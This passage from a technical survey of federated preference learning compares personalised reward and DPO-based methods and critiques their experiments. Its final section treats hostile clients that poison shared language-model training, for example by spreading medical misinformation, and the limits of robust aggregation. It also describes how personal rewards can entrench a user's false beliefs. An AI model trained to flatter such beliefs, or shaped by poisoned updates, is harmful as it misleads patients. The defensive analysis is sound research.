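$$\|z - p_{\text{assigned}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|PP^{\top} - I\|^2,$$

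where the rows of $P$ are the prototypes. The first term pulls $z$ towards the assigned prototype, and the second keeps the prototypes at right angles to each other.

At the end of a round, each client sends the server its trained parameters, its number of examples, and the average mean and variance of its $z$. Those averages take only 256 bytes, but they summarise the client's preferences. The server sends them to the clients in the next round, so if the method works as intended, the server and the other clients can see whose preferences are alike.

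After federated training, the server trains one policy with DPO. The policy takes $z$ as an extra input, and the selector labels pairs of generated answers for a given $z$. In principle, each clinic gets replies in its own style from a shared model.

### A term that ignores the answers

The selector's formula, as Koo and colleagues print it, doesn't seem able to represent a style. It adds two sets of scores for the choices "A" and "B":

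$$\text{scores}(A,B\mid z) = \text{base}(x,A,B) + f(z).$$

The term $f(z)$ doesn't depend on the answers, so for a client with a fixed $z$ it can only favour the first position or the second. Suppose the base scores for the tablet replies are tied, and $f(z)$ puts the first position ahead by 2 for a client that likes short replies. The selector then picks the short reply 88% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. VPL for language models avoids this because it feeds $z$ and the answer's representation into the same network, which can learn how they interact.

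During training, the encoder also receives the pair whose label the selector must predict, with the chosen answer marked. So $z$ may encode the position of the chosen answer rather than the user's lasting preferences. For Qwen, Koo and colleagues hide the base scores about half the time to make the selector use $z$. On those steps, the selector must predict the position from $z$ alone, which it can do reliably only if $z$ encodes that position. The code may differ from the printed formula, but if it doesn't, the selector cannot personalise its choices.

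### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Koo and colleagues compared FedVPA-GP with FedBiscuit and FedDPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They again split the clients evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness, and used two prototypes to match. They also added FedVPL as a baseline, a federated version of VPL with the standard prior and no prototypes. The table gives the percentage of each method's answers that a GPT-4-family judge preferred to the starting model's, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness.

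| Method | Qwen-2 0.5B, 10 clients | Qwen-2 0.5B, 100 clients | Gemma-2B, 10 clients | Gemma-2B, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 48.1 / 77.3 | 41.5 / 67.2 | 52.3 / 83.1 | 41.2 / 75.3 |
| FedBiscuit | 48.9 / 75.1 | 42.3 / 69.4 | 51.7 / 82.5 | 43.4 / 76.1 |
| FedVPL | 62.2 / 84.6 | 53.1 / 77.3 | 66.8 / 89.2 | 53.3 / 80.4 |
| FedVPA-GP | 66.5 / 89.2 | 55.2 / 82.3 | 73.2 / 96.3 | 60.2 / 92.5 |

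FedVPA-GP scores highest in every column, but FedVPL already achieves most of the gain over FedBiscuit. With Qwen and ten clients, FedVPL beats FedBiscuit by 13.4 points on helpfulness, and FedVPA-GP beats it by 17.6. Koo and colleagues show plots in which FedVPL's $z$ has collapsed. With a collapsed $z$, FedVPL would amount to a single selector and should do about as well as FedBiscuit. Since it does much better, either $z$ still carried information or something other than personalisation raised the win rates.

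In the ablation, adding the prototype loss to FedVPL improved both win rates, and combining it with the shared prior gave the best results. Koo and colleagues plot $z$ for the full method and find that the two kinds of client are neatly separated. The plot can't show that $z$ predicts users' choices, because the prototype loss encourages this separation directly.

When the number of helpfulness clients rose from two to eight out of ten, FedVPA-GP's helpfulness rate rose from 64.9% to 68.3% and its harmlessness rate fell from 90.3% to 87.2%. FedBiscuit's rates changed about twice as much. FedVPA-GP's smaller change is encouraging but odd, because with eight clients of one kind, dividing the clients into groups of equal size puts at least three of the eight with the other two. If the prototypes were responsible for the smaller change, those three should have been served badly.

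The measurements are also weak. The judge had to choose which reply was "more helpful and harmless", so its choices could not separate the two preferences the clients were supposed to hold. The trained model's answer always came first, which would inflate every win rate if the judge favours that position. With at most 30 answers per evaluation, a win rate of 66% has a sampling error of about nine points. The paper reports spreads of one to three points without explaining what they cover.

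### Group-debiased training: averaging as a starting point

Kim and colleagues, in their August 2026 paper, think that averaging is useful even when clients conflict, provided each client trains the result further on its own data. This is nearly the opposite of the view of Koo and colleagues, who want to stop the server from erasing those conflicts by averaging.

They reason that predicting a preference requires detecting what distinguishes the two answers, such as their length, and learning which the client prefers, such as the longer or the shorter one. Every client's selector needs to detect the same differences, so averaging the selectors strengthens that ability. Clients disagree about which answer is better, so opposite preferences cancel. The averaged selector can therefore detect the differences but starts out favoring neither answer, and a few local steps are enough for it to learn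 the client's preference.

Their experiment with 40 simulated clients in four equal groups fits this account. After 200 rounds, the single averaged selector was right 50.4% of the time. On average, it scored the preferred answer 2.4 higher than the other when it was right and 2.3 lower when it was wrong. Ten local steps raised its accuracy to 93.5%. A selector trained on everyone's pooled data also started near 50%, but its margins were about 16 in both cases, and ten steps raised its accuracy only to 52.2%.

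More local steps between averages made the federated selector easier to personalise afterwards, although this benefit largely disappeared when the learning rate was ten times smaller. In the example of the hundred clients, extra local steps changed which preference won. Which preference wins matters less here, because no client uses the shared selector without personalising it first.

The bias appears when the groups have different sizes. With 15 clients in each of the two groups that preferred elementary answers and five in each group that preferred PhD-level ones, the averaged selector strongly favored the majority's preferences. On the pairs it got wrong, it was off by 27 on average. Ten steps of local training moved almost all of those pairs in the right direction but corrected only 2% of them, and overall accuracy stayed at 62%.

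FedGD, their remedy, has three phases.

1. For the first half of the rounds, the server trains several selectors and regroups the clients by loss, as in FedBiscuit but without forcing the groups to be equal. At each regrouping, it resets the selectors to a common reference model so that they don't keep what they learned from earlier members.
2. The server discards these selectors, keeps the groups and trains a new single selector. It samples clients so that every group is equally likely to be heard. Within a group it weights clients by their amount of data, and then it gives every group the same weight.
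3. Each client trains the shared selector on its own pairs and keeps the result.

If one group has 15 clients and the other has five, with equal amounts of data, a client in the smaller group has three times the influence of one in the larger. This would be contentious as a rule for choosing a common reward. It does less harm in a starting point for local training, but a client that can't train locally must use a selector that performs close to chance where tastes conflict.

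The table compares FedGD with the ordinary averaged selector after 400 rounds in total. "First" means after 10 local steps for simulated clients and 80 for the real summary labellers. "Last" means after 80 local steps for simulated clients and 240 for the labellers.

| Clients | Averaged selector: start, first, last | FedGD: start, first, last |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal groups | 50.4, 92.5, 94.7 | 49.2, 94.6, 94.3 |
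| Simulated, unequal groups | 55.6, 90.6, 93.8 | 55.0, 92.4, 93.8 |
| Real labellers | 60.8, 61.5, 63.0 | 60.6, 61.7, 64.4 |

With twice as many rounds, the ordinary selector reached 90.6% after ten local steps with unequal groups, so the imbalance had mainly slowed it down. Both methods end at the same accuracy there, so FedGD's advantage is speed. FedGD also doesn't need to find the true groups. It reached between 91.0% and 92.8% after ten steps when allowed two, three or four groups.

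With the real labellers, FedGD finished 1.4 points ahead in a single run, and sampling error on 1,700 test choices is about 1.2 points. It also led with two larger models, by 1.8 points with a Qwen model and 0.9 with Gemma, so there may be a small real effect. But switching from the smallest model to Gemma raised the ordinary selector's accuracy by more than eight points. With Gemma, local training improved that selector by only 0.2 points. The labellers had agreed on standards, which may have left little to personalise.

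Koo and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to data too scarce for a client to work out its own $z$, while Kim and colleagues attribute it to a shared model that starts too far from what minorities want. Neither team tested the other's method. A direct comparison would give FedVPA-GP and a locally trained selector the same few pairs and test both on each client's held-out choices.

### Simulated tastes and personal ones

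The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF are a poor model of two users. They contain different response pairs, so no two clients in the experiment disagree about the same pair. If the instruction the raters followed can be inferred from the conversation, a single reward model could learn both standards, as with the Reddit questions. Most people also want both qualities and differ in how much of one they would give up for the other, so they would fall between the two prototypes.

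The tastes in difficulty and humour that Kim and colleagues simulated look more like differences between patients. But each simulated client follows its rule on every pair, and a language model wrote the answers to fit the styles. With the same base model, accuracy was 94% with these clients and 64% with real labellers, which gives some idea of how much easier the simulation is.

### A new user with few comparisons

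Poddar and colleagues imagine a short survey where a new user answers two to eight questions from a fixed set and the encoder infers $z$ from the answers. Whether eight answers are enough depends on how informative each one is. Suppose there are two known kinds of user, and each picks the answer typical of its kind 70% of the time. Guessing a user's kind from the majority of five answers is right 84% of the time, and using nine answers raises this to 90%.

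That assumes the two kinds of user disagree on every question. If they disagree on one in five, a system needs about 45 random comparisons to get nine useful ones. He and colleagues' annotators disagreed with the majority about that often. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* gives its models 60 comparisons per user in one test, though the task was simulated control, not chat.

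Choosing the questions well reduces the number needed. Poddar and colleagues pick the pairs whose answers should give the most information about $z$. In simulated control tasks, this matched the performance of random questions with half as many. This suits federated training because the server can write the survey from public prompts and each client can run the encoder itself.

To test new clients, Koo and colleagues trained on ten clients and inferred $z$ for ten others without updating the model. FedVPA-GP's helpfulness rate fell from 65.3% for the training clients to 63.2% for the new ones, and its harmlessness rate fell from 94.3% to 91.2%. FedVPL's helpfulness rate fell by seven points and its harmlessness rate by nearly nine. But the new clients supplied their whole local datasets, not a handful of comparisons, and they had the same two kinds of preference as the training clients. A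 patient whose taste matches neither prototype would get a $z$ that the policy had never trained on.

FedGD could adapt to an unfamiliar preference because it updates the selector itself, but Kim and colleagues didn't test it on clients who had not taken part in federated training. Their simulated clients had about 1,200 training comparisons each, and the real labellers averaged several thousand. Ten local steps with 16 comparisons each use 160 in total. If a new patient had provided only eight, training would have to reuse each one 20 times, which would risk overfitting.

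### From better predictions to better answers

None of these experiments shows that a reward model that better predicts a person's choices leads to answers the person likes more. Poddar and colleagues trained policies in simulated control, where personalised rewards helped robots reach each user's preferred goal, but their main language results concern reward-model accuracy. Kim and colleagues report only accuracy. Koo and colleagues report the quality of the final answers but not the selector's accuracy, and their judge had no information about the clients.

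Selector accuracy and policy quality may not be closely related. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the policies from FedBis and FedBiscuit differed widely in quality although the selectors were almost equally accurate. A policy also produces answers unlike those in the preference pairs, and a selector fitted to one client's few hundred choices could misjudge those answers more badly than a shared selector would.

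The clients in Kim and colleagues' method would also need a way to use their selectors. A phone probably couldn't train a private policy, but the server could send several replies for the client's selector to choose from. This keeps the personal reward private, but the patient gets a short reply only if one of those replies is short.

### Reinforcing what a user already believes

A reward model fitted to one person can learn that person's mistakes along with their tastes. Suppose a patient believes that antibiotics cure colds and keeps choosing replies that agree. A pooled reward model would probably favour the replies chosen by patients who know better, while a personal one would favour agreement. This can entrench the error, because once most replies agree with the patient, later comparisons contain few that don't, and the reward model gets little evidence to correct it.

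Koo and colleagues acknowledge that extreme personalisation could create "filter bubbles" and reinforce harmful biases. They answer that their method models harmlessness explicitly, and that a deployed system would still need safety guardrails. The first point is weak because harmlessness is just one of two preferences in their data, and the method is designed to give clients in the helpfulness group a different $z$. If the clients' choices had concerned length and humour instead, no prototype would have represented harmlessness.

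Poddar and colleagues argue for personalised rewards because a single reward reflects the majority, or the small group of people who set the rules, and can ignore a minority with legitimate needs. This is a good reason to personalise how much a reply explains, but a much weaker reason to personalise its factual claims, such as whether antibiotics work on colds.

A developer could separate accuracy from personal preference with a reward like FedRLHF's, provided the cap on the personal term is low enough that a wrong reply can't outscore a correct one. This works only where someone can check accuracy, and many medical replies mix facts with judgements about what to stress. Researchers could measure how much personalisation reduces accuracy by training on clients who hold opposite false beliefs and comparing the replies before and after personalisation. Neither FedVPA-GP nor FedGD has had such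 a test.

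## FedDPO, FedPDPO and Par-S²ZPO: training without a separate reward model

Because a reward is hard to define and personalise, a developer might try to do without one. With DPO, the clinics have no reward model to average. In other methods, people compare two versions of the policy, or two options, during training. All these methods still have to turn conflicting choices into one set of shared parameters.

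### The reward inside a DPO-trained policy

DPO's loss comes from solving the penalised objective backwards. For a given reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

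The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's score from another's. This leaves the policy's implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio of the policy to the reference model. DPO fits this implicit reward to the preference pairs the same way ordinary training fits a reward model.

The value of $\beta$ determines how strongly a preference shifts the policy away from the reference model. Suppose one clinic's doctors pick the short reply 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2, and the reference model gives both replies equally often. At $\beta=1$, a fully trained policy also gives the short reply 88% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds of the short reply rise to 20, and the policy gives the long reply about once in 485 million answers, although the doctors picked it 12% of the time.

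If a server averaged the log-probabilities of the clients' DPO-trained policies and rescaled them, the combined policy's implicit reward would be the average of theirs, up to a constant for each prompt. FedAvg averages parameters instead, which has roughly the same effect while the clients' copies stay close together. For the hundred clients who judged the tablet replies, the number of local steps again determines which reply gets the higher implicit reward.

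### FedDPO

*OpenFedLLM* (2024) introduced FedDPO, the starting point for the later methods. It uses DPO because RLHF with a reward model needs two stages of training and is often unstable, and a failed run is hard to debug or restart across many clients.

FedDPO starts from a model that already follows instructions and trains it with FedAvg, using the DPO loss for the local steps. The starting model serves as the reference throughout training. Keeping the reference fixed matters because the implicit reward measures distance from it. If the clients replaced the reference with the latest shared policy every round, the clinic in the example above would push the log-odds up by another 20 each time, and the policy would never converge.

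*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, presented at ICML in 2026, gives the first convergence analysis of federated DPO. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, point out that its bound has a floor proportional to the gradient diversity

$$\kappa^2 = \frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L - \nabla L_i\|^2,$$

where $L_i$ is client $i$'s DPO loss and $L$ the average over all $N$ clients. With a fixed learning rate, neither more rounds nor more communication lowers that floor. The tablet example shows why. Each client's slope is again $\sigma(d)-p_k$. Training changes the shared score difference $d$ but not the gaps between the clients' probabilities $p_k$, so $\kappa^2$ stays at 0.18 even when $d$ reaches its best value.

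Reaching that best value would not help the forty clients much either. The bound is on the slope of the average loss, which is zero when the policy fits the pooled choices as well as it can.

### FedPDPO: a private head and an explicit reward

*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of each client's policy private. All clients start from the same frozen language model and share a LoRA adapter, but each has a private output head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into probabilities for the next word. A small private "bottleneck" network between the adapter and the head mixes shared and local features.

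The second change deals with the implicit reward. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which implicit rewards generalised poorly to preferences unlike the training data, and they expect this to get worse when clients' data differ. Each client therefore trains a private reward head $h_i$, which gives an answer a score. If $\Delta_{\mathrm{ir}}$ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{er}} = h_i(x,y_c)-h_i(x,y_r)$ is the gap between the head's scores, the client minimises

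$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{ir}} + w\,s\,\Delta_{\mathrm{er}})\big).$$

The factor $s$ rescales the head's gaps to the same average size as the log-ratio gaps, and the weight $w$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. The method therefore has an explicit reward for each client, although it began by dropping the reward model.

The reward head changes which pairs the policy learns from. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the log-ratio gap is 10 and the rescaled head gap is 15. Without the head, the policy update is proportional to $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. With the head, this factor falls to $\sigma(-2.5)=0.08$, because the head already accounts for the choice. If the head ranks the pair wrongly by the same amount, the factor rises to 0.62. The policy therefore learns more from the pairs that the head gets wrong. Zhu and colleagues justify the loss by proving that adding a correction to a Bradley–Terry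 margin leaves the formula logistic, but this would be true of any correction, even a useless one.

In each round, a client first trains its private parameters with the adapter fixed, then trains the adapter with the private parameters fixed, and uploads only the adapter. The server averages the adapters' $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, weighting clients by data size. With DistilGPT-2, a small model with 82 million parameters, each client trains about 39 million parameters and shares 0.3 million.

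The experiments used three kinds of data split.

- In the film-review data, the preferred text continues a review positively and the rejected one negatively. Zhu and colleagues sorted the pairs from easy to hard by the gap between their reward scores and gave each client a different range.
- In the code data, the preferred program is the more secure one, and each client has different programming languages.
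- In the mixed setting, one client has WebGPT (answers to open questions), one has PyDPO (Python code) and one has UltraFeedback (general instructions).

The baselines combine DPO or PPO with FedAvg and with four personalised federated learning methods. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability. "Best rival" is the strongest of the four personalised methods.

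| Data | FedDPO | Best rival | FedPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 3 clients | 82.7 | 83.4 | 87.4 |
| Film reviews, 10 clients | 76.5 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Secure code, 3 clients | 93.5 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Secure code, 11 clients | 84.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| Mixed: WebGPT | 52.9 | 55.4 | 58.9 |
| Mixed: PyDPO | 85.5 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Mixed: UltraFeedback | 66.5 | 68.0 | 69.9 |

FedPDPO beat the best rival in every case, by 1.7 to 4.8 points, and results varied by less than half a point over five runs. With the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, it led by an average of 2.4 points in the mixed setting. Part of the lead may come from extra training, since FedPDPO clients make an additional pass over their data in every round to train the private components of the model.

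However, these clients don't disagree. Every film-review client prefers positive text and every code client prefers secure code, so a single reward could serve each group. The experiments test only differences in difficulty and subject.

Zhu and colleagues also don't show how much the clients gained from each other. They claim an advantage over isolated training, but they report no results for a model that a client trained alone. A clinic would want to see that comparison before joining, since clients share less than 1% of the parameters they train. The closest evidence is that raising the shared adapter's rank from 4 to 64 increased average accuracy from 86.5% to 88.6%, but a larger adapter also gives each client more capacity of its own.

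The evidence for the explicit reward is stronger. On film reviews with ten clients, removing the reward head lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 81.9%, and removing the bottleneck lowered it to 82.4%. The accuracy measure doesn't use the head's scores, so the head must have improved the policy itself. But each client's test pairs resemble its training pairs, so this is a weak test of generalisation to unfamiliar preferences. No test replaced the private output head with a shared one while keeping everything else the same.

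DPO beat PPO with every federated method, but the PPO baseline was simplified. It scored existing preference pairs with one frozen reward model and generated no new answers, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary PPO.

Jiang and Sarkar's pFedDPO reverses FedPDPO's division. Clients train and share the whole language model and keep their LoRA adapters private. Each adapter is meant to absorb what is specific to its client, so that updates to the shared model conflict less. The convergence bound then has a smaller residual diversity $\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2$ in place of $\kappa^2$, but it gains a term for adapters that haven't finished training. This doesn't reduce communication, because clients still upload an update for the full model.

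Jiang and Sarkar tested this with five clients, each with 120 preference pairs. The slope of the loss was lower than with FedDPO, and accuracy was similar, at about 80%. They measured accuracy on the training pairs, so a model that had memorised them would also score well. Measured diversity fell by 85–90% during training. They note that training progress explains part of the fall, and give no matching curve for FedDPO.

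### Par-S²ZPO: one bit from each client

DPO clients still have to compute gradients for a language model, which may be too much for a phone. Par-S²ZPO, by Wang and colleagues, replaces gradients with trial and error. "Zeroth-order" in the paper's title means training uses only comparisons of outcomes. The server divides the policy's $d$ parameters into $K$ blocks, one for each client, and repeats four steps.

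1. The server draws a random +1 or −1 for every parameter and sends the list $v$ to all clients.
2. Client $k$ makes a second version of the policy by adding $\mu v_k$ to the current parameters $\theta$. Here $v_k$ equals $v$ on the client's own block and zero elsewhere, and $\mu$ is the size of the change.
3. The client generates rollouts with both versions, and its judges say which version did better. The client reports $O_k=+1$ if they prefer the changed version and −1 if they prefer the current one.
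4. Everyone updates the policy with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} O_k v_k.$$

For example, suppose the policy has four parameters, two per client, and $v=(+1,-1,-1,+1)$. Each client sends one bit to report whether it likes or dislikes the change to its own two parameters. If the first client likes its change and the second dislikes its own, the parameters move in the direction $(+1,-1,+1,-1)$.

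Judging is harder than in DPO. The judges must compare two batches of $D$ rollouts from policies that barely differ and decide which batch is better on average. They must repeat this every round because the policy keeps changing. The clinics could use their stored preference pairs only to train an automatic judge, which would bring back a learned reward.

All the judges in the experiments were simulated. Each client had a panel of 100 judges, and each judge chose the better batch with a probability of 50% plus one percentage point per point of difference in average reward. For a gap of 10 points, one judge is right 60% of the time and the majority of the panel is right 97% of the time. On three of the four simulated robots, a single client trained for 150 rounds, which amounts to 15,000 votes. Another panel of 100 at the server compared each updated policy with the old one and could reject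 the update. A group of clinics has no such central panel, and to appoint one, it would have to decide whose preferences the panel should hold.

The convergence theorem bounds the slope that remains in the policy's value $V$, its expected reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{Hd}{T}} + \mu d + \frac{K\epsilon_D}{\mu} + \frac{K}{\mu}\,\varsigma^{-1}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac4N}\right).$$

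$H$ is the length of an episode, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $N$ is the number of pairs of batches each client compares per round. $\epsilon_D$ is roughly the smallest difference between policies that the judges can detect from batches of $D$ rollouts, and $\varsigma(x)$ is how far the panel's chance of picking the better batch exceeds one half when the reward gap is $x$. The second term grows with $\mu$ because large changes to the policy are too coarse, while the last two terms grow as $\mu$ shrinks because small changes are hard to judge.

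From this, Wang and colleagues derive that the bound doesn't depend on the number of clients if the total number of judged rollouts is fixed. With more clients, training takes fewer rounds. The derivation assumes that the server redraws the blocks at random in every round, whereas the published algorithm sets them once.

The theorem also doesn't cover the experiments. Since $\varsigma$ can't exceed one half, the last term is defined only if $N$ is at least 16, and the experiments used $N=1$. For language models, the obstacle is the first term, which stays constant only if the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The robots' networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, or a few thousand parameters, so a model with a billion would need at least 100,000 times as many rounds. Actual training could need fewer, since the theorem gives only an upper bound, but nobody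 has tested the method on text.

The robots started from policies already trained with PPO. For the same number of judged rollouts, they performed about equally well with 1, 5, 10 and 15 clients, except the walking robot, which scored 2,434 with one client and 2,649 with five. Par-S²ZPO also beat a version based on FedAvg, in which each client changes the whole network, on all four robots. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the 32 possible updates that five blocks allow, but five clients that each accept or reverse their own change to the whole network can also produce 32 combinations. Averaging five independent directions shortens the step by a factor of about 2.2, which may explain some of the difference in performance, depending on how the optimiser rescales steps.

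### Dueling bandits: a provable case

Researchers can prove more when the learner only has to choose from a given list. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options from the list, shows them to a user and learns which one the user prefers. *Federated Linear Dueling Bandits* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies $N$ clients that do this together. It assumes a Bradley–Terry model in which option $x$ has the score $f(x)=\theta^\top\phi(x)$, with known features $\phi(x)$ and unknown weights $\theta$.

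The measure of success is regret, which counts what users lose while the system is learning:

$$2f(x^*) - f(x_1) - f(x_2),$$

where $x^*$ is the best option on the list. If three replies score 3, 2 and 0 and the system shows the last two, the regret for that round is 4. It is zero only if the system shows the best reply twice.

Each client first picks the reply with the highest estimated score. To pick the second, it adds a bonus to the estimated score for differing from the first reply in ways that the clients have rarely compared. In the practical version of the algorithm, after every $\tau$ rounds, each client sends the server the gradient of its Bradley–Terry loss and a matrix that records which feature differences it has compared. The server adds up the gradients and matrices, updates the estimate of $\theta$ and returns it to the clients.

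The choices themselves stay with the clients, but when $\tau=1$, the default in the experiments, the server can still work out what the user preferred, in terms of features. The gradient from a single comparison points exactly opposite to the winner's features minus the loser's, and the server can get the size of that difference from the matrix. Larger values of $\tau$ mix several comparisons together.

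In the idealised version, where the clients exchange gradients until the estimate is exact in every round, the average regret per client after $T$ rounds is at most of the order

$$d + \frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\kappa_\mu\sqrt{N}},$$

where $d$ is now the number of features. Regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. A hundred clients also cut the second term to a tenth of what one client would face alone. The constant $\kappa_\mu$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over all pairs of options, and it can make the bound very loose. If two options differ by 5, $1/\kappa_\mu$ is at least 150.

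The bound for the practical version has an extra term, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this bound no longer shows a benefit from adding clients. In their experiments on synthetic data and film ratings, adding clients did improve results.

These guarantees assume that all clients have the same $\theta$. Huang and colleagues tested the assumption by adding random noise to each client's weights. Regret rose with the noise, but the algorithm still performed well. At the highest noise level, two clients would disagree about roughly one random pair in five. The clients' weights scatter around a common centre, so the shared estimate remains a fair guide for almost everyone. It would not be a fair guide for two groups with opposite tastes.

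### How each method settles a conflict

Adding a private part to the policy doesn't determine what the shared part will contain. In the tablet example, let each of the hundred clients add a private number $\phi_k$ to the shared score difference $d$. The total must be 2 for the sixty clients and −5 for the forty. Each client can reach its total by adjusting $\phi_k$, whatever $d$ is, so the data don't determine $d$.

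The training procedure determines $d$. If the shared and private numbers start at zero and have the same learning rate, with equal weight for every client, $d$ equals the average of the private numbers throughout training. It ends at half of −0.8, or −0.4. If the private numbers have twice the learning rate, it ends at −0.27. A new clinic that hasn't yet trained a private part would use the shared part alone. With $d=-0.4$ and $\beta=0.1$, that policy gives the short reply 2% of the time, although 53% of the pooled choices were for the short reply. FedPDPO's weighting by data size would move this default further towards the clinics with the most preference pairs.

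The same example shows a weakness in the bound for pFedDPO. If each private part can fit its client perfectly at any value of $d$, the shared part has zero slope for every client, and $\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2$ is zero. The floor in the bound then disappears because the clients have stopped learning from one another, so a low $\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2$ could mean that clinics would do just as well training alone.

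In Par-S²ZPO, the outcome can depend on which parameters each client controls. Suppose the log-odds of the short reply are $\theta_1+\theta_2$. A client that wants short replies controls $\theta_1$, and one that wants long replies controls $\theta_2$. Each round raises $\theta_1$ and lowers $\theta_2$ by the same amount, so both parameters grow without limit in magnitude while the replies stay the same. If $\theta_2$ has twice the effect on the replies, long replies become more likely. Redrawing the parameter blocks at random would even this out. The sixty clients would then prevail over the forty, however strong the forty's preferences were, because a single bit can't convey the strength of a preference. With a panel at the server, neither group could move the policy in a direction the panel disliked.

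The bandit algorithm adds up the gradients of all comparisons, so conflicting preferences have the same effect as in pooled training. If every client keeps comparing the short and long replies equally often, the shared estimate rates the short one slightly higher, and the system shows it first to everyone. Each of the forty clients then loses at least 5 in every round. Their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the guarantee fails for them. Personalised versions of federated bandits exist for users who give numerical ratings, but Huang and colleagues don't offer one for comparisons.

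## Telling an unusual preference from a faulty or hostile one

The methods so far assume that the clients' recorded choices reflect their real preferences. Suppose the doctors at ten clinics all pick the short reply to the tablet question 88% of the time, but a software fault at three clinics swaps the labels. In the records from those three, the short reply wins only 12% of the time. Across all ten clinics it wins 65% of the time, and the fitted score difference falls from 2 to 0.63. The three clinics would have sent the same records if their doctors really preferred the long reply or if the clinics had lied, so no statistical test on the records can tell these cases apart.

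Some faults look even more like a difference in taste. Jiang and colleagues point out that DPO clients with different reference models optimize different rewards, even if their policies are identical. Suppose two clinics both want the short reply to score 2 higher than the long one, with $\beta=1$. One has the current reference, which gives both replies equally often, so it trains towards log-odds of 2 for the short reply. The other missed an update, and its old reference gives the short reply log-odds of −3. It therefore trains towards −1, which pulls the shared policy towards the long reply even though both clinics prefer the short one.

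The same problem arises with hostile clients. Jiang and colleagues compare a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both could send the server the same update, and Jiang and colleagues write that no existing method handles this.

### Two dissenters among ten clients

Engineers call a client Byzantine if it might send anything, through a fault or malice. They have designed several aggregation rules to limit the damage such a client can do. The median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops the few highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

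Suppose eight clinics score the short reply above the long one by 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. Two others prefer the long reply by 5. The trimmed mean here drops two values at each end.

| Rule | Eight clinics only | Two more at −5 | Two more at −500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 0.60 | −98.40 |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

The median and the trimmed mean give the same result whether the two clinics send −5 or −500. This protects the other eight from a broken device, but it also means the strength of the two clinics' preference has no effect.

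The median can remove a minority's preference even when nobody opposes it. For a model with many parameters, the server takes the median of each parameter separately. Suppose one clinic cares only about brevity, a second only about warmth and a third only about cited sources, so their reward weights are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean gives each quality a weight of one third, but the median gives all three a weight of zero.

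*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) acknowledges in its impact statement that filtering out outliers may discard minority perspectives, and describes a fundamental trade-off between inclusivity and robustness.

### The measured cost of robust rules

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured this trade-off on medical prediction tasks, using the real division of patients among four or six hospitals or regions. With no attacker, the median and similar rules gave the least influence to the participants that sent the most distant updates. In the heart disease task, this was the smallest hospital, which had 30 training patients and received about half of an equal share of influence. In the skin lesion task, it was the largest centre, which had 53% of the images.

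Using the median instead of an equally weighted mean raised average accuracy on heart disease from 70.9% to 72.8%, but lowered it on skin lesions from 49.6% to 44.3%. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, lowered skin-lesion accuracy to 23.2%. Centred clipping, which shortens distant updates instead of dropping them, barely reduced accuracy on any task.

When the median was weighted by data size, the skin-lesion centre with 53% of the images determined the whole result, even when every centre was honest. Under the same weighting, a clinic with more than half the preference pairs would set the shared reward alone.

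Malkani also separated the damage done by a hostile hospital from the damage of losing its honest data. With median aggregation, accuracy fell by about 19 points when the largest heart-disease hospital turned hostile, and by just as much when it did not take part. Mistakenly excluding a large honest client can therefore be as harmful as the attack the server wanted to prevent.

Distance is also a poor test of harm. In one of Malkani's experiments, the hostile hospital's updates stayed within the normal spread of the honest ones. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under median aggregation and only 0.3 under mean aggregation. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make the model less fair to some groups but barely change its overall accuracy, so distance-based rules have nothing to detect.

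These were small diagnostic models, and Malkani could use patients' true diagnoses to check whether giving a hospital less weight had helped. No such check is available when a server gives less weight to a clinic's preferences about replies.

There is less evidence for language models. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) simulated ten clients training Llama3.1-8B, 30% of them malicious. A version of Krum that averages several updates raised a rule-based safety score from 51.7 to 60.2 on one mix of datasets but lowered it from 49.4 to 46.0 on another. The trimmed mean didn't improve the score on either mix. One possible reason is that the server sampled only three clients per round. If it sampled them uniformly at random, malicious clients were the majority in about 18% of rounds, and a rule that favors the majority's updates would have favored theirs in those rounds.

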